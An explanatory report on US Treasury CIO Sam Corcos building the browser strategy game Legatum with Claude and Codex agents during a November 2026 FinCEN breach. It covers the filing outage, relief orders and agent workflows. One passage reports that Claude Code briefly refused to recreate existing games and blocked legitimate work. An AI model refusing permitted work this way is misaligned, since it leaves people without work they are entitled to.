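# Sam Corcos, the AI-built game Legatum and the November 2026 breach at FinCEN

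## Who is Sam Corcos, and what was the dispute about?

Sam Corcos is the chief information officer (CIO) of the United States Treasury, responsible for the department's computer systems. In November 2026 he was criticised over Legatum, a strategy game in the style of *Civilization VI* that he was building with AI programs. *Treasury CIO's Civ Clone Shipped 60 Updates During the FinCEN Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) dates the game's public release to 22 November. On the evening of 24 November the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspected financial crime, announced that an intruder had accessed some of its systems and that it had taken some systems offline. Large institutions could not use the channel for sending those reports in bulk. Legatum continued to receive updates, and on 25 November the press first reported that this was happening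 during the breach. Critics accused Corcos of working on a game during a break-in at his own department, and he replied that the computers were doing the work on their own. No published evidence links the game to the breach.

Jason Koebler (2026) broke the story on the news site 404 Media shortly after 7 a.m. Washington time, in *Treasury CIO Is Vibe Coding a 'Civilization' Clone During Treasury Department Hack*. He reported that new theme music for the game's Aztecs, a new unit for its Egyptians and changes to its help text had all appeared while FinCEN's website carried a warning of disrupted service. That afternoon, AJ Dellinger (2026) wrote in *Treasury's CIO Is Vibe Coding a 'Civilization' Clone During a Cybersecurity Crisis* that Corcos appeared to have been busy with other projects, "or at least his AI agents have been."

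Much of the dispute concerns that qualification. The updates are public and dated, but IBTimes UK's *Trump's Treasury Tech Chief Faces Scrutiny for Vibecoding a Video Game* (2026) noted that the records do not show how much official time Corcos spent on the game. Headlines that place his work "during the hack" also claim more than anyone outside the investigation knows. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reported on 25 November that FinCEN had not disclosed how long the intrusion lasted. Readers can therefore compare the dates of the updates with those of the notice and the outage, but not with those of the break-in.

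### From Levels to the Treasury

Corcos came to government from Levels, a glucose-monitoring health start-up. Jacqueline Sweet (2025), in *As a DOGE Bro Sets Up Shop at Treasury*, named two of his co-founders: Casey Means, whom President Trump later nominated for surgeon general, and Josh Clemente, a former SpaceX engineer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz provided early funding. In the financial disclosure that ProPublica's *Samuel Corcos* is based on, he listed himself as chief executive and board member of Levels from June 2019 and said he would remain employed there. The disclosure describes his position when he filed it, so it does not establish what he was doing for Levels in November 2026.

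He entered the Treasury through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that the Trump administration set up in January 2025 and that Elon Musk first led. By early March 2025, according to Sweet, he was one of DOGE's representatives at the Treasury and its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). His official title was special advisor, and he had said he was committed to spending six months in Washington.

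He stayed much longer. FedScoop's *DOGE rep Sam Corcos is Treasury's new chief information officer, source says* first reported his promotion, citing one person inside the department who had heard that Corcos was introduced as CIO at a meeting of the Treasury bureaus' CIOs. The trade publication MeriTalk gave his start date as May 2025, based on his LinkedIn profile. In June 2025 Sweet still described the appointment as interim. The Treasury Department's *Chief Information Officer (CIO) Leadership* page lists him simply as CIO, but labels several of the people under him "acting", including the official in charge of cybersecurity operations. His full title, according to the disclosure form, is Deputy Assistant Secretary for Information Systems and Chief Information Officer.

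In August 2026 he added three posts at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles purchasing and property for much of the federal government. The GSA confirmed them to MeriTalk:

- acting director of Technology Transformation Services, a unit that helps other agencies with their technology
- acting deputy commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, the purchasing arm
- acting assistant commissioner of Login.gov, the account with which members of the public sign in to federal websites

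Corcos held four senior posts when FinCEN announced the breach. The dispute concerns his Treasury post, the only one that gave him responsibility for the department's systems.

### FinCEN and the reports it collects

The Treasury set up FinCEN in April 1990 to gather and analyse intelligence on money laundering, the practice of disguising criminal income as lawful income. In May 1994 the bureau also became a regulator. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the bureau requires banks and other financial businesses to keep records and file reports, and it combines those reports with other information for investigators to use.

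FinCEN's power to demand reports comes from a 1970 law, commonly called the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress has since amended several times. Despite its name, the act lets the Secretary of the Treasury require financial institutions to keep records and file reports. Most of the reports filed are of two kinds. A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. Whether it files a suspicious activity report depends on its own judgement.

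The rule for banks is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. A bank must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any one of the following:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to hide such money.
- The customer has designed the transaction to get around the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, for instance by splitting a large cash deposit into small ones.
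- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank has looked at the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

None of these requires proof of a crime. A shop assistant whose account normally receives a monthly wage could be reported for receiving $40,000 and sending it abroad the same day, even if they had done nothing illegal.

The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts. If it cannot identify a suspect, it may take another 30 days, but never more than 60 in total. In urgent cases, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. Because of these deadlines, trouble with the filing system became a problem for banks within days.

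Both banks and the government must keep the reports secret. A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed one. A bank that receives a subpoena for a report must refuse to hand it over and must notify FinCEN of the request. Government employees may not disclose a report unless their official duties require it. An intrusion at the bureau that stores millions of these reports was therefore bound to cause alarm, although, according to Novaknown, a FinCEN spokesperson has said there is no evidence that the database holding them was breached.

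FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, roughly 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. About 335,000 filers, including banks, credit unions, brokerages and casinos, submit reports of some kind.

A FinCEN tool lets 464 federal, state and local agencies search the collection. Searches of all kinds totaled 63.9 million in the year, more than 61 million of them by certain federal agencies that have the data integrated into their own systems. IRS criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against the collection (IRS, 2026). In nearly 80% of their investigations, the main subject was associated with at least one suspicious activity report. In the same year, the FBI arrested 5,957 people whom it could tie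 to reports under the act.

Figures like these show how often investigators look at the reports, not how often the reports make a difference. A person under investigation for fraud may have a report on file that taught the investigators nothing new. The share of investigations that the reports started is more informative. In the IRS unit, 11.7% of investigations began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, and FinCEN says about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. The reports therefore started roughly one in ten of the unit's investigations, while in most cases they added to an inquiry that already existed.

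### Vibe coding and coding agents

Nearly every article about Legatum describes it as "vibe coded". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in a post on X that AlgeriaTech dates to 2 February 2025. In Karpathy's sense, the programmer tells an AI in ordinary language what the software should do, accepts the code without studying it, pastes in any error messages and tries again. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists", as Definable quotes him. In a post a year later, which TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* reproduces, he recalled that the AI of early 2025 was good enough mostly for "fun throwaway projects", demonstrations and experiments.

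The phrase spread quickly, and Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025, but its meaning loosened. In *Agentic Engineering*, Addy Osmani (2026) complained that people now apply it to anything from a weekend experiment to a disciplined process in which AI writes the code and engineers supervise. Karpathy had come to prefer "agentic engineering" for supervised professional work. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Anna Gutowska (2026) defined the term as using engineering expertise to direct and oversee AI agents as they develop software.

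This report uses "vibe coding" broadly, to mean making software by telling an AI in plain language what is wanted and leaving it to write the code. This meaning implies nothing about how much attention Corcos paid to the code, whereas Karpathy's original meaning would imply that he paid hardly any. The journalists who applied the term to Legatum were not making a technical finding about how closely he supervised the work.

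The main change between Karpathy's post and Legatum was the tool. Early chatbot users had to copy code out of a conversation, run it and report any problems back to the chatbot. A coding agent, which is an AI program with access to a project's files and permission to run commands on a computer, does those steps itself. Given a request, it reads the relevant code, writes a change, runs the software or its tests and corrects any errors, repeating the cycle until the tests pass or it stops without succeeding. Two such agents are Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI. According to the project's own description, quoted by Koebler, Legatum is "built largely with AI coding agents" and uses both Claude and Codex.

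Koebler acknowledged in the same article that current agents can often work for hours or days with little human intervention. Steady updates are therefore weak evidence that a person is at the keyboard. They are also weak evidence that nobody is, because someone has to decide what the agents should make and can give them new instructions at any time.

### How a change reaches the game

Most of what outsiders know about how Legatum was made comes from its code repository, an online store of the game's code and the history of every change to it. The repository is on GitHub, a website that hosts many such projects, and anyone can read it. Each recorded change is called a commit and has a time and a short description. Changes are often first submitted as a pull request, a proposal to add one or more commits to the main version of the code. When someone with permission accepts the proposal, the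 pull request is "merged" and the change becomes part of the game.

The new Egyptian unit that Koebler wrote about began with a remark from Corcos to Claude: "I like Chariot archers for egypt, their current special unit is lame." Claude then wrote code that gave Egypt a different unit. The proposed change became pull request 142, which Koebler cited as evidence that the idea was Corcos's own. After the merge, a commit with the new unit appeared in the public history while FinCEN was displaying a warning about its offline systems.

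The later argument draws on two kinds of evidence from this short trail, the wording of the request and the time on the commit. The wording is good evidence that Corcos played the game, or at least thought about it, and told the agent what he wanted. The commit time is much less informative about him. It shows when the change was recorded, which may be minutes or hours after the instruction, and doesn't show how long anyone worked.

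Members of the public can post issues on Legatum's repository to report bugs or request features. After the press reports, people began using them to complain about the breach. Frank Landymore (2026), in *Top Treasury Official Is Too Busy Vibe Coding a Crappy Video Game*, described an issue in which someone used the space for a proposed solution to demand that Corcos delete the repository and fix the Treasury's security. A reply under Corcos's name closed the issue as off-topic, saying the page was for bugs and ideas about the game. The reply ended with "Generated by Claude Code".

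## What happened at FinCEN, and what could banks no longer do?

The break-in that people complained about on Legatum's page became public on 24 November, but by then banks had been having trouble with their filings for almost a week. *US Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after a cybersecurity incident* (Constantin, 2026), relying on the news site The Deep Dive, dates the start of the trouble to 18 November. Companies that help institutions file said automated batches of reports stopped going through to FinCEN that day. On Friday 20 November, the bureau posted an alert about a disruption to its batch service.

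The following Tuesday evening, FinCEN posted a more serious notice at the top of its filing website. The agency was now investigating "a cybersecurity incident" in which someone had gained "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems". According to ABC News' *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems* (2026), the notice added that FinCEN had taken some systems offline "as a proactive measure". The website still worked, though some services might be temporarily unavailable.

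The notice reports that an intruder got into some systems and that FinCEN itself switched some systems off. It does not say whether these were the same systems, or when either event happened.

### Sending reports in bulk

Banks could not file on paper instead. According to FinCEN's *Filing Information*, institutions have had to use electronic reports since 1 April 2013, and these are available only through the BSA E-Filing System, named after the Bank Secrecy Act. An employee can log on to its website and fill in a report. A large institution can instead use Secure Data Transfer Mode (SDTM), the channel that failed. *US Treasury's FinCEN Hit by Cyber Breach* (Faisal, 2026) describes SDTM as a way to submit batches of reports directly from an institution's own systems.

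With SDTM, the bank's software sends finished reports in batches, so nobody has to copy each one into a form on the website. FinCEN runs a separate system where institutions can test their batch software before sending real reports.

Losing SDTM doesn't affect a credit union that files two reports a week through the website. It affects a large bank much more, mostly because of the number of large cash transactions the bank has to report. Nationally, reports of these transactions outnumber suspicious activity reports by more than four to one. FinCEN received about 72,000 reports a day of the two kinds combined in fiscal 2025, across all filing methods.

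Suppose a bank has 500 reports to send each day and an employee needs 15 minutes to enter one by hand. The bank would need 125 hours of typing a day, or about 16 full-time employees. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a working website was little help to the heaviest filers. Retyping also introduces mistakes, and a wrong digit in an account number could keep an investigator from finding the report.

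The outage cut off banks' routine way of delivering reports on suspicious transactions. Banks could still watch for such transactions, investigate them and write the reports. They could also enter the most pressing reports on the website while the rest waited.

### The relief order

On 24 November, the day of the breach notice, FinCEN issued an order numbered FIN-2026-R002 that gave some filers more time. Constantin lists three groups that it covers:

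- financial institutions that used SDTM as of 18 November
- companies due to file a beneficial ownership report, which names the people who own or control a company
- people who must update a FinCEN identifier, a number that can stand in for someone's personal details on an ownership report

The second group is smaller than it sounds because, according to the consultancy BDO, a final rule in August 2026 permanently exempted American companies from ownership reporting and left only certain foreign companies to file. Banks benefited most from the order.

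Anything that these filers owed between 18 November and 29 December became due on 30 December, so the extra time ranged from one day to about six weeks. The table shows how the order affects a suspicious activity report with the usual 30-day limit.

| Bank first detects the facts | Usual deadline | Deadline under the order | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | 18 November | 30 December | 42 |
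| 9 November | 9 December | 30 December | 21 |
| 29 November | 29 December | 30 December | 1 |
| 30 November | 30 December | 30 December | 0 |

Reports without an identified suspect can be delayed the longest, because banks already have up to 60 days to file them. If a bank detected the facts on 19 September and used all of that time, its report was due on 18 November. With the extension, the bank could lawfully file as late as 102 days after detecting the facts. Otto noted that filing delays can slow the flow of information to federal authorities.

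The order also lets a backlog build up. At the 2025 rate, about 550,000 suspicious activity reports and 2.5 million cash reports would fall due in the six weeks it covers. The real backlog must be smaller, since many institutions do not use SDTM and others could send their reports as soon as the service returned. But if SDTM stayed down until late December, the largest banks would all try to send six weeks of reports at about the same time. According to Faisal, FinCEN said it might revise or extend the relief depending on how the restoration went.

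Institutions that did not use SDTM got no extension. That makes sense if the website worked normally for them, but FinCEN had warned that some of the website's services might be unavailable too. Under the terms Constantin reports, a small bank that could not use one of those services would still have had to meet its usual deadline.

The order left banks' other anti-money-laundering duties in place, including monitoring transactions. FinCEN also kept its Financial Institutions Hotline open for banks that needed to get information to law enforcement quickly. A bank that discovered an ongoing laundering scheme on 25 November could therefore report it by phone that day, but would still have to file the written report.

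Banks also answer to their own regulators, whose examiners could have cited them for late reports under parallel reporting rules despite FinCEN's order. On 25 November four agencies ruled this out in a joint statement, which Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026) summarises. The agencies were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks.

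The four agencies promised not to take supervisory or enforcement action over reporting failures caused by the disruption. The promise has the same scope as FinCEN's relief and changes automatically with it, so if FinCEN extended the relief, the agencies would not need to issue a second joint statement.

### What FinCEN had and had not said

According to a FinCEN spokesperson cited in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks, were involved in the investigation. The spokesperson also said that investigators had so far found no evidence of a breach of the database of banks' reports or the databases of company owners.

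That is reassuring as far as it goes. If intruders had copied the reports, people under suspicion might have learned that their banks had reported them, which the secrecy rules exist to prevent. But the statement came within about a day of the announcement, while the investigation was still going on. By 26 November FinCEN had not disclosed:

- who the intruders were (no group had claimed responsibility)
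- how they got in
- when they got in, and how long they had access
- which systems they reached
- whether they took or altered any data
- when the affected systems would return to normal

The statement about the databases does not settle whether data was stolen, because an organisation also keeps sensitive information in other places. In an earlier breach at the OCC, intruders got into the email accounts of executives and employees. According to the OCC, the messages included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which the agency used in its examinations. CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident* cites a Bloomberg report that the intrusion exposed more than 150,000 emails from 103 bank regulators. Intruders at FinCEN could likewise have found confidential material without getting into either set of databases,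 though nothing published shows that they did.

The OCC case also suggests how long such questions can take to answer. The Stack's *Department of Treasury declares major incident over OCC breach* dates the discovery to 11 February 2025 and the OCC's report of the incident to 8 April. The OCC first notified the public on 26 February, but it classified the intrusion as a major incident only later, based on a review of the emails' contents that was still unfinished. FinCEN's statements of 24 and 25 November came at a much earlier stage.

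### Did the break-in cause the outage?

FinCEN had not answered this either. The passage of its order quoted in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (Markovic, 2026) refers only to "a service disruption that is hindering filers' ability to adhere to reporting obligations". The Deep Dive pointed out that the order does not mention a cyberattack. The bank regulators also called it a service disruption, as did the ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication for bankers, in its report on the new deadline.

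The known dates fit several explanations. FinCEN may have discovered an intruder on or before 18 November and deliberately shut down SDTM, disclosing the reason six days later. The intruder may have damaged the service. Or SDTM may have failed for some ordinary reason, and the break-in may have been discovered separately or while engineers were investigating the fault.

The disruption was probably connected to the intrusion. FinCEN announced the intrusion and the relief on the same day, and said it had deliberately taken systems offline. Markovic also inferred from the scope of the order that the disruption had affected the services for ownership reports and FinCEN identifiers as well as SDTM. A deliberate shutdown, or a fault in something that all three share, would explain this better than a fault in SDTM alone. The order doesn't mention an attack, but this is weak evidence against a connection,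 since FinCEN needed only to establish that filers could not file.

Why SDTM went down affects how to interpret the dates of Legatum's updates. If FinCEN shut it down because it had found an intruder, then someone at the bureau knew about the break-in at least four days before the game's public release on 22 November. If SDTM failed for another reason, officials may have learned of the intrusion only shortly before they announced it. Even the first possibility would not establish when Corcos learned of the break-in, although the Treasury's cybersecurity staff report to his office.

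### Other breaches in the federal government

FinCEN was one of several agencies dealing with intruders that month. Also on 24 November, the New York Times reported a breach that exposed unclassified information at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's spy agencies. Otto described the target as a system for analysing open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material, and wrote that it was unclear whether the breach was connected to FinCEN's.

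The hackers in the CIA case allegedly used Artex, a platform from China that works with any large language model and automatically carries out several stages of a break-in. Greig, who reports that allegation, does not link Artex to FinCEN. Days earlier, the FBI had said it was investigating a breach involving a database of fugitives that law enforcement agencies use. The Department of Agriculture had taken several systems offline after a breach of its own.

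Greig also lists the departments of Defense, Transportation and Justice and the federal bankruptcy courts among the agencies that suffered outages or data breaches from cyberattacks during 2026. Markovic adds the Department of Homeland Security. With so many agencies affected, the break-in at FinCEN is little evidence that the Treasury's defences were worse than other agencies'. Judging them would require knowing how the intruders got in.

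The Treasury also had serious intrusions before Corcos became CIO. In December 2024 a breach there began with remote-support software from BeyondTrust, which later confirmed that the problem had affected 17 of its customers. The hackers reached computers used by Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, and her deputy, Adewale Adeyemo. Greig links that breach to US charges against twelve Chinese nationals, two of them officers in China's Ministry of Public Security.

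The OCC discovered its email intrusion two months after that breach, and about three months before Corcos says he started as CIO. The government had not attributed the intrusion to any group or country when the OCC classified it as a major incident. Greig, writing in November 2026, says Chinese state-backed groups have been accused of Treasury breaches in both 2024 and 2025, but he reports no such accusation over the FinCEN break-in.

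In early 2026, while Corcos was CIO, FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit* reported an inspector general's finding that FinCEN had not complied with applicable laws, regulations and government-wide standards in managing Bank Secrecy Act data. The finding concerns the same reports that investigators were checking in November, but no published evidence connects those failings with the break-in.

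## What is Legatum, and how do AI agents build a game like it?

Legatum is in Corcos's personal GitHub account, and its readme, the repository's introductory file, does not mention the Treasury. The fullest published account of the readme is *米財務省CIOがAIで作るCiv風4X「Legatum」 ブラウザで無料* (2026), from the Japanese games site 2game.info. The game is free and open source, and it runs in a web browser on a desktop or laptop. One game takes three to six hours.

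Legatum is a "historical 4X on a hex map", according to its readme as reported in GamesRadar+'s *US Treasury official using Claude to create a Civilization clone*. In a 4X game the player explores a map, expands a territory, exploits its resources and exterminates rivals, and a hex map is a grid of six-sided tiles. Legatum deliberately resembles *Civilization VI*: according to the readme, people who have played that game already know the basics, such as founding cities and choosing research. The readme also includes a statement that Legatum is an independent work with no connection to *Civilization* or its developer, Firaxis.

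Players choose one of 11 factions, among them Rome, the Mongols, Sparta, the Aztecs and Switzerland. Each faction has an advantage and an offsetting weakness. Players advance through nine eras and 45 technologies and compete for victory points. These come from sources such as achievements in each era, rivals' capitals and faction-specific objectives. A solo player wins by reaching 10 points and keeping them for 10 turns.

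Legatum's main difference from *Civilization VI* is that all factions, whether controlled by a person or the computer, give their orders at the same time, and the game then resolves them together. Legatum also has no navies. Two people can play online as a team against six computer-controlled factions, with one player's browser acting as the server.

The game is still in development, and players cannot carry over a saved game when the rules change. The rules seem to change often. One pull request was titled "Breakable Walls (rules 62): a Walls bar that never regrows, Civ-style", which suggests that they had reached their 62nd version. Novaknown nevertheless called the game "pretty good".

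### The tools

In a post on X reproduced in *As The U.S. Treasury Is Targeted By A Cybersecurity Attack* (Parker, 2026), Corcos wrote that most of the work on Legatum was done by Opus 5.5 "orchestrating a bunch of iterative loops". Anthropic makes this model, which belongs to its Claude family, and Claude Code is the program that lets it read files and run commands. Koebler reported that the project also used OpenAI's Codex, but no published account identifies which parts of the game Codex wrote.

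Most of the art came from OpenAI's image models, through ChatGPT, but scripts in the repository draw the icons and heraldry as SVG files, which describe pictures as lines and shapes in text. A coding agent can write such a script as it would any other code.

The repository also includes CLAUDE.md, which contains the agents' instructions. Claude Code reads a file with this name when it starts work on a project. The owner can use it to explain how the code is organised, which tests to run and what the agents must not do, instead of repeating this in every request.

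Around 27 October, Anthropic added a rule for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code against recreating specific existing games, according to Blake (2026), *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games*. Developers complained, and Anthropic acknowledged that the rule had blocked some legitimate work. It loosened the ban in early November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported that Claude would now offer to build an original game in the requested genre instead. Although the press calls Legatum a clone, it has its own name, art and turn system, so it seems closer to an original game in the genre than to a recreation. No published source shows that the rule hindered its development.

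### From a request to a finished change

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the program running it has to replace older text with a summary, which loses detail. This is one reason to divide a big job among several agents. A lead agent tracks the overall goal and gives each sub-agent a smaller task, with only the material it needs. "Orchestrating" in Corcos's post presumably refers to this kind of arrangement.

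Corcos's post does not explain how he set up his loops. A typical sequence for a change like the breakable walls would be:

1. A person states a goal or a complaint in plain words, for instance that damaged city walls should stay damaged.
2. The lead agent reads the instruction file and the relevant code, then splits the job. One sub-agent might get the combat rules, another the bar that displays a wall's strength and a third the help text.
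3. Each sub-agent writes its part, along with tests. A test might create a wall with 50 points, attack it for 20, and check that it has 30 points left both immediately and ten turns later.
4. The sub-agents run their tests, read any error messages and rewrite the code until the tests pass.
5. The lead agent combines the parts, runs all the game's tests in case the change has broken something else, and submits a pull request.
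6. The owner merges the pull request, or an agent does so if the owner has given it permission.
7. The lead agent takes up the next task, which may come from a list, a player's bug report or a new remark by the owner.

Nobody has to be present between the request and the merge. If the owner also lets agents merge changes and work through a list of tasks, the cycle can continue overnight. The owner can intervene at any point, as Corcos did with his remark about Egypt's unit.

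### Balancing the game by simulation

Tests like the one for walls can show that a rule works as intended, but not that the game is fair. To check fairness, developers can have the computer play against itself many times and count how often each faction wins. The Legatum project published the results of 2,112 such games, dated 22 November. Egypt won 21.4% of them and Rome 2.3%.

At three to six hours a game, one person playing full-time would need three to six years to finish 2,000 games. Playing that many also makes the results more reliable. In 100 games, a faction as weak as Rome would win about two, so one extra win by luck would raise its win rate by half. Over 2,000 games, luck would rarely move its win rate by more than about one percentage point.

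An agent can therefore use the results much as it uses a failed test. It might make Rome's soldiers cheaper, run another 2,000 games and see whether Rome wins more often. If Rome's win rate rose from 2.3% to 8%, the agent could keep the change, but a rise to 30% would be an overcorrection, and the agent could try a smaller discount. Koebler reported that the updates during the breach included balance changes, though no published evidence connects any of them to the simulated games.

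The gap between Egypt and Rome is more informative than either figure alone, because the published accounts do not give the number of factions in each simulated game. In a perfectly balanced game, each faction would win 12.5% of the time with eight factions and 25% with four. 2game.info notes that the figures predate the special objectives that Egypt and Rome later received, so the gap may have changed.

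A more basic limitation of simulation is that Rome may have lost because its rules were weak or because the computer played it badly. A skilled person might do much better with it. Data from real players would help to show which explanation is right, and Legatum collects some. The browser version sends the developer a record of each game, including the orders and scores but not the players' names. Players cannot turn this off, but copies built from the source code send nothing. The developer may also use the records to train or test AI.

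### A hobby project with a detailed record

Another game made with Claude gives a better idea of how much a person does in such a project. In February 2026, a programmer used an older model, Opus 4.6, to rebuild *Robot Battle*, a childhood favorite in which players write small programs that control tanks in an arena. According to tgvashworth's *How I rebuilt a game from my childhood using Claude*, the work took about 98 prompts, 77 sub-agents and 18 commits. Claude wrote that account from its records of the sessions, and the programmer reviewed and edited it.

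The project began with five agents researching separate questions in parallel, such as how to simulate the physics and how to design the language for controlling the tanks. Claude then specified what information each part of the game would pass to the next, so one agent could write the graphics using made-up data before another had finished the physics. Other agents reviewed security and tried out the game in a browser.

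Claude wrote 11,000 lines of code and another 22,000 lines of tests. The programmer wrote perhaps 50 words of code but made every significant design decision. He also watched the tanks fight, which revealed faults that the tests had missed. One tank was supposed to move from side to side while firing, but an early version drove into a corner and destroyed itself. Getting that tank right took about seven rewrites. Automated testing worked better in other cases. For example, randomly generated programs exposed a fault in the new language that hand-written tests had not caught.

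The project took roughly one Sunday, plus early mornings and evenings over two more days, and the programmer said he could easily do other things at the same time. This gives some support to the idea that an official could have a game built without giving it his full attention. But this programmer gave more than five instructions for every commit. On a project where agents choose their own tasks from a list, one instruction could produce dozens of commits.

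### Why a familiar turn-based game suits agents

In March 2026 a researcher at METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, was looking for tasks too hard for them. He asked Opus 4.6 to build simplified versions of two popular card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, that would run in a text window. He expected it to fail, but it produced two games that were mostly playable, though they had many faults.

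He gave several reasons why such games are unusually easy for AI. They already exist, so the model does not have to invent a game and make it fun. Their rules are precise, and fans have documented them at length online. Text conveys most of what the player needs to know. The games are also turn-based, so nothing depends on reaction times or movement across the screen.

Most of this applies to a game modelled on *Civilization VI*. A map is more visual than a hand of cards, but the computer can store it as text that lists each tile's terrain, owner and units. An agent can then check the result of a battle by comparing numbers. Legatum's new features are harder, since no guide to *Civilization VI* explains how to balance Switzerland or resolve everyone's orders simultaneously.

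In *AI Can't Recreate Thrust (But It Can Help You Understand It)*, by contrast, Randall (2026) describes asking Claude for a browser version of a 1986 action game in which the player steers a ship through caverns against gravity and momentum. He called the first result "slop". The game's appeal lies in how the ship handles, and Randall later used AI to extract the physics from the original code.

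The METR researcher's version of *Slay the Spire* cost about $20 in computing and his version of *Balatro* about $6. He estimated that building either one himself would have taken two to eight weeks, though some of his colleagues thought a person could do it faster. The faults ranged from slightly wrong card effects to a map that was hard to navigate and special items that did nothing. When he asked for all the features of the originals, the first attempts were much worse, and the interface of the full *Balatro* was so broken that he could not play it.

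In July he examined *Slay the Spire* again and found more problems that probably only close inspection or an experienced player would reveal. In his experience, models' work often looks good at first and worse the more closely someone examines it. That is a reason to be cautious about early praise for Legatum, especially since a full game takes hours.

Models have improved since then. In November 2026 Christoph Salge used Opus 5.5, the main model behind Legatum, to build a game from a three-page concept he had written as a student. The player is an alien stranded on prehistoric Earth who must help humanity develop the technology to repair a spaceship. Salge (2026) reports in *Escape from Earth* that the first playable version took 17 minutes but was too easy. A second version, with more conflict, took 10 minutes. For the third, he worked out a longer design with Claude, which then took 30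 minutes to build the game.

Salge found the result impressive but thought the interface was bloated and some features were unnecessary. He had spent a few hours on the instructions, and the model built the game in about an hour. His game is not a copy of an existing one, so an agent can build a game without a famous example to follow if a person supplies a clear enough design.

### How long can agents work alone?

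METR publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do without help. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and calculates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said that time horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

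A time horizon of 20 hours, for example, would refer to the time a skilled person would need for the task, not how long an agent can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times the speed, an agent would finish a 20-hour task in four hours.

An agent can also run for much longer than its time horizon if the work consists of small, separate jobs. METR gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that each take a person an hour, which it counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Much of the work on Legatum was like this. Adding music for the Aztecs does not depend on fixing the walls, so a loop could make such changes for days, even with a model whose time horizon was only a few hours. The time horizon is more relevant to whether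 an agent could complete a large, connected job, such as rewriting the game's whole combat system, in one attempt.

Estimates of a model's time horizon are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR itself put the horizon of Opus 4.5, an older Claude model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20.

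Results on tidy test tasks may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company data with projections based on METR's measure, at an 80% success rate. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Agents are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Game development involves both kinds of work. An agent can check for itself whether a wall loses the right number of points, but it still benefits from a person's opinion on whether a new unit makes Egypt more fun to play.

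## How much of the work did Corcos do himself during the breach?

Corcos says the AI did the work. When the economist Alex Tabarrok asked him about the game on X, he replied that "the computers are doing it on their own", Novaknown reported. The reply's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, shows that it was posted at 12:17 a.m. Washington time on Wednesday 25 November. FinCEN had posted its breach notice the evening before.

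Taken literally, the reply means that the agents both chose what to make and made it. It could also mean only that they wrote the code after he told them what he wanted, which is true of almost any vibe-coded project. In that case, he could have spent ten minutes a day on the game or ten hours.

### The pace before and after the notice

The figures for how often the game changed come from Novaknown, a minor news site that counted the pull requests merged into Legatum. It counted by UTC dates, so in November each of its days begins at 7 p.m. the day before in Washington.

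| Period, in Washington time | Merged pull requests | Length | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m. Saturday 21 November to 7 p.m. Tuesday 24 November | 114 | at most 72 hours | at least 1.6 |
| 7 p.m. Tuesday 24 November to 2:38 a.m. Thursday 26 November | 60 | 31.6 hours | 1.9 |

The earlier rate is a minimum because the game went public at some point on 22 November, and the merges may not have started at the beginning of that day. If they started 12 hours into it, the earlier rate would also be 1.9 an hour. Even if they started at midnight, the pace rose by only about 20% afterwards, and with counts this small, that difference could easily be chance. Novaknown called the later pace usual for the project.

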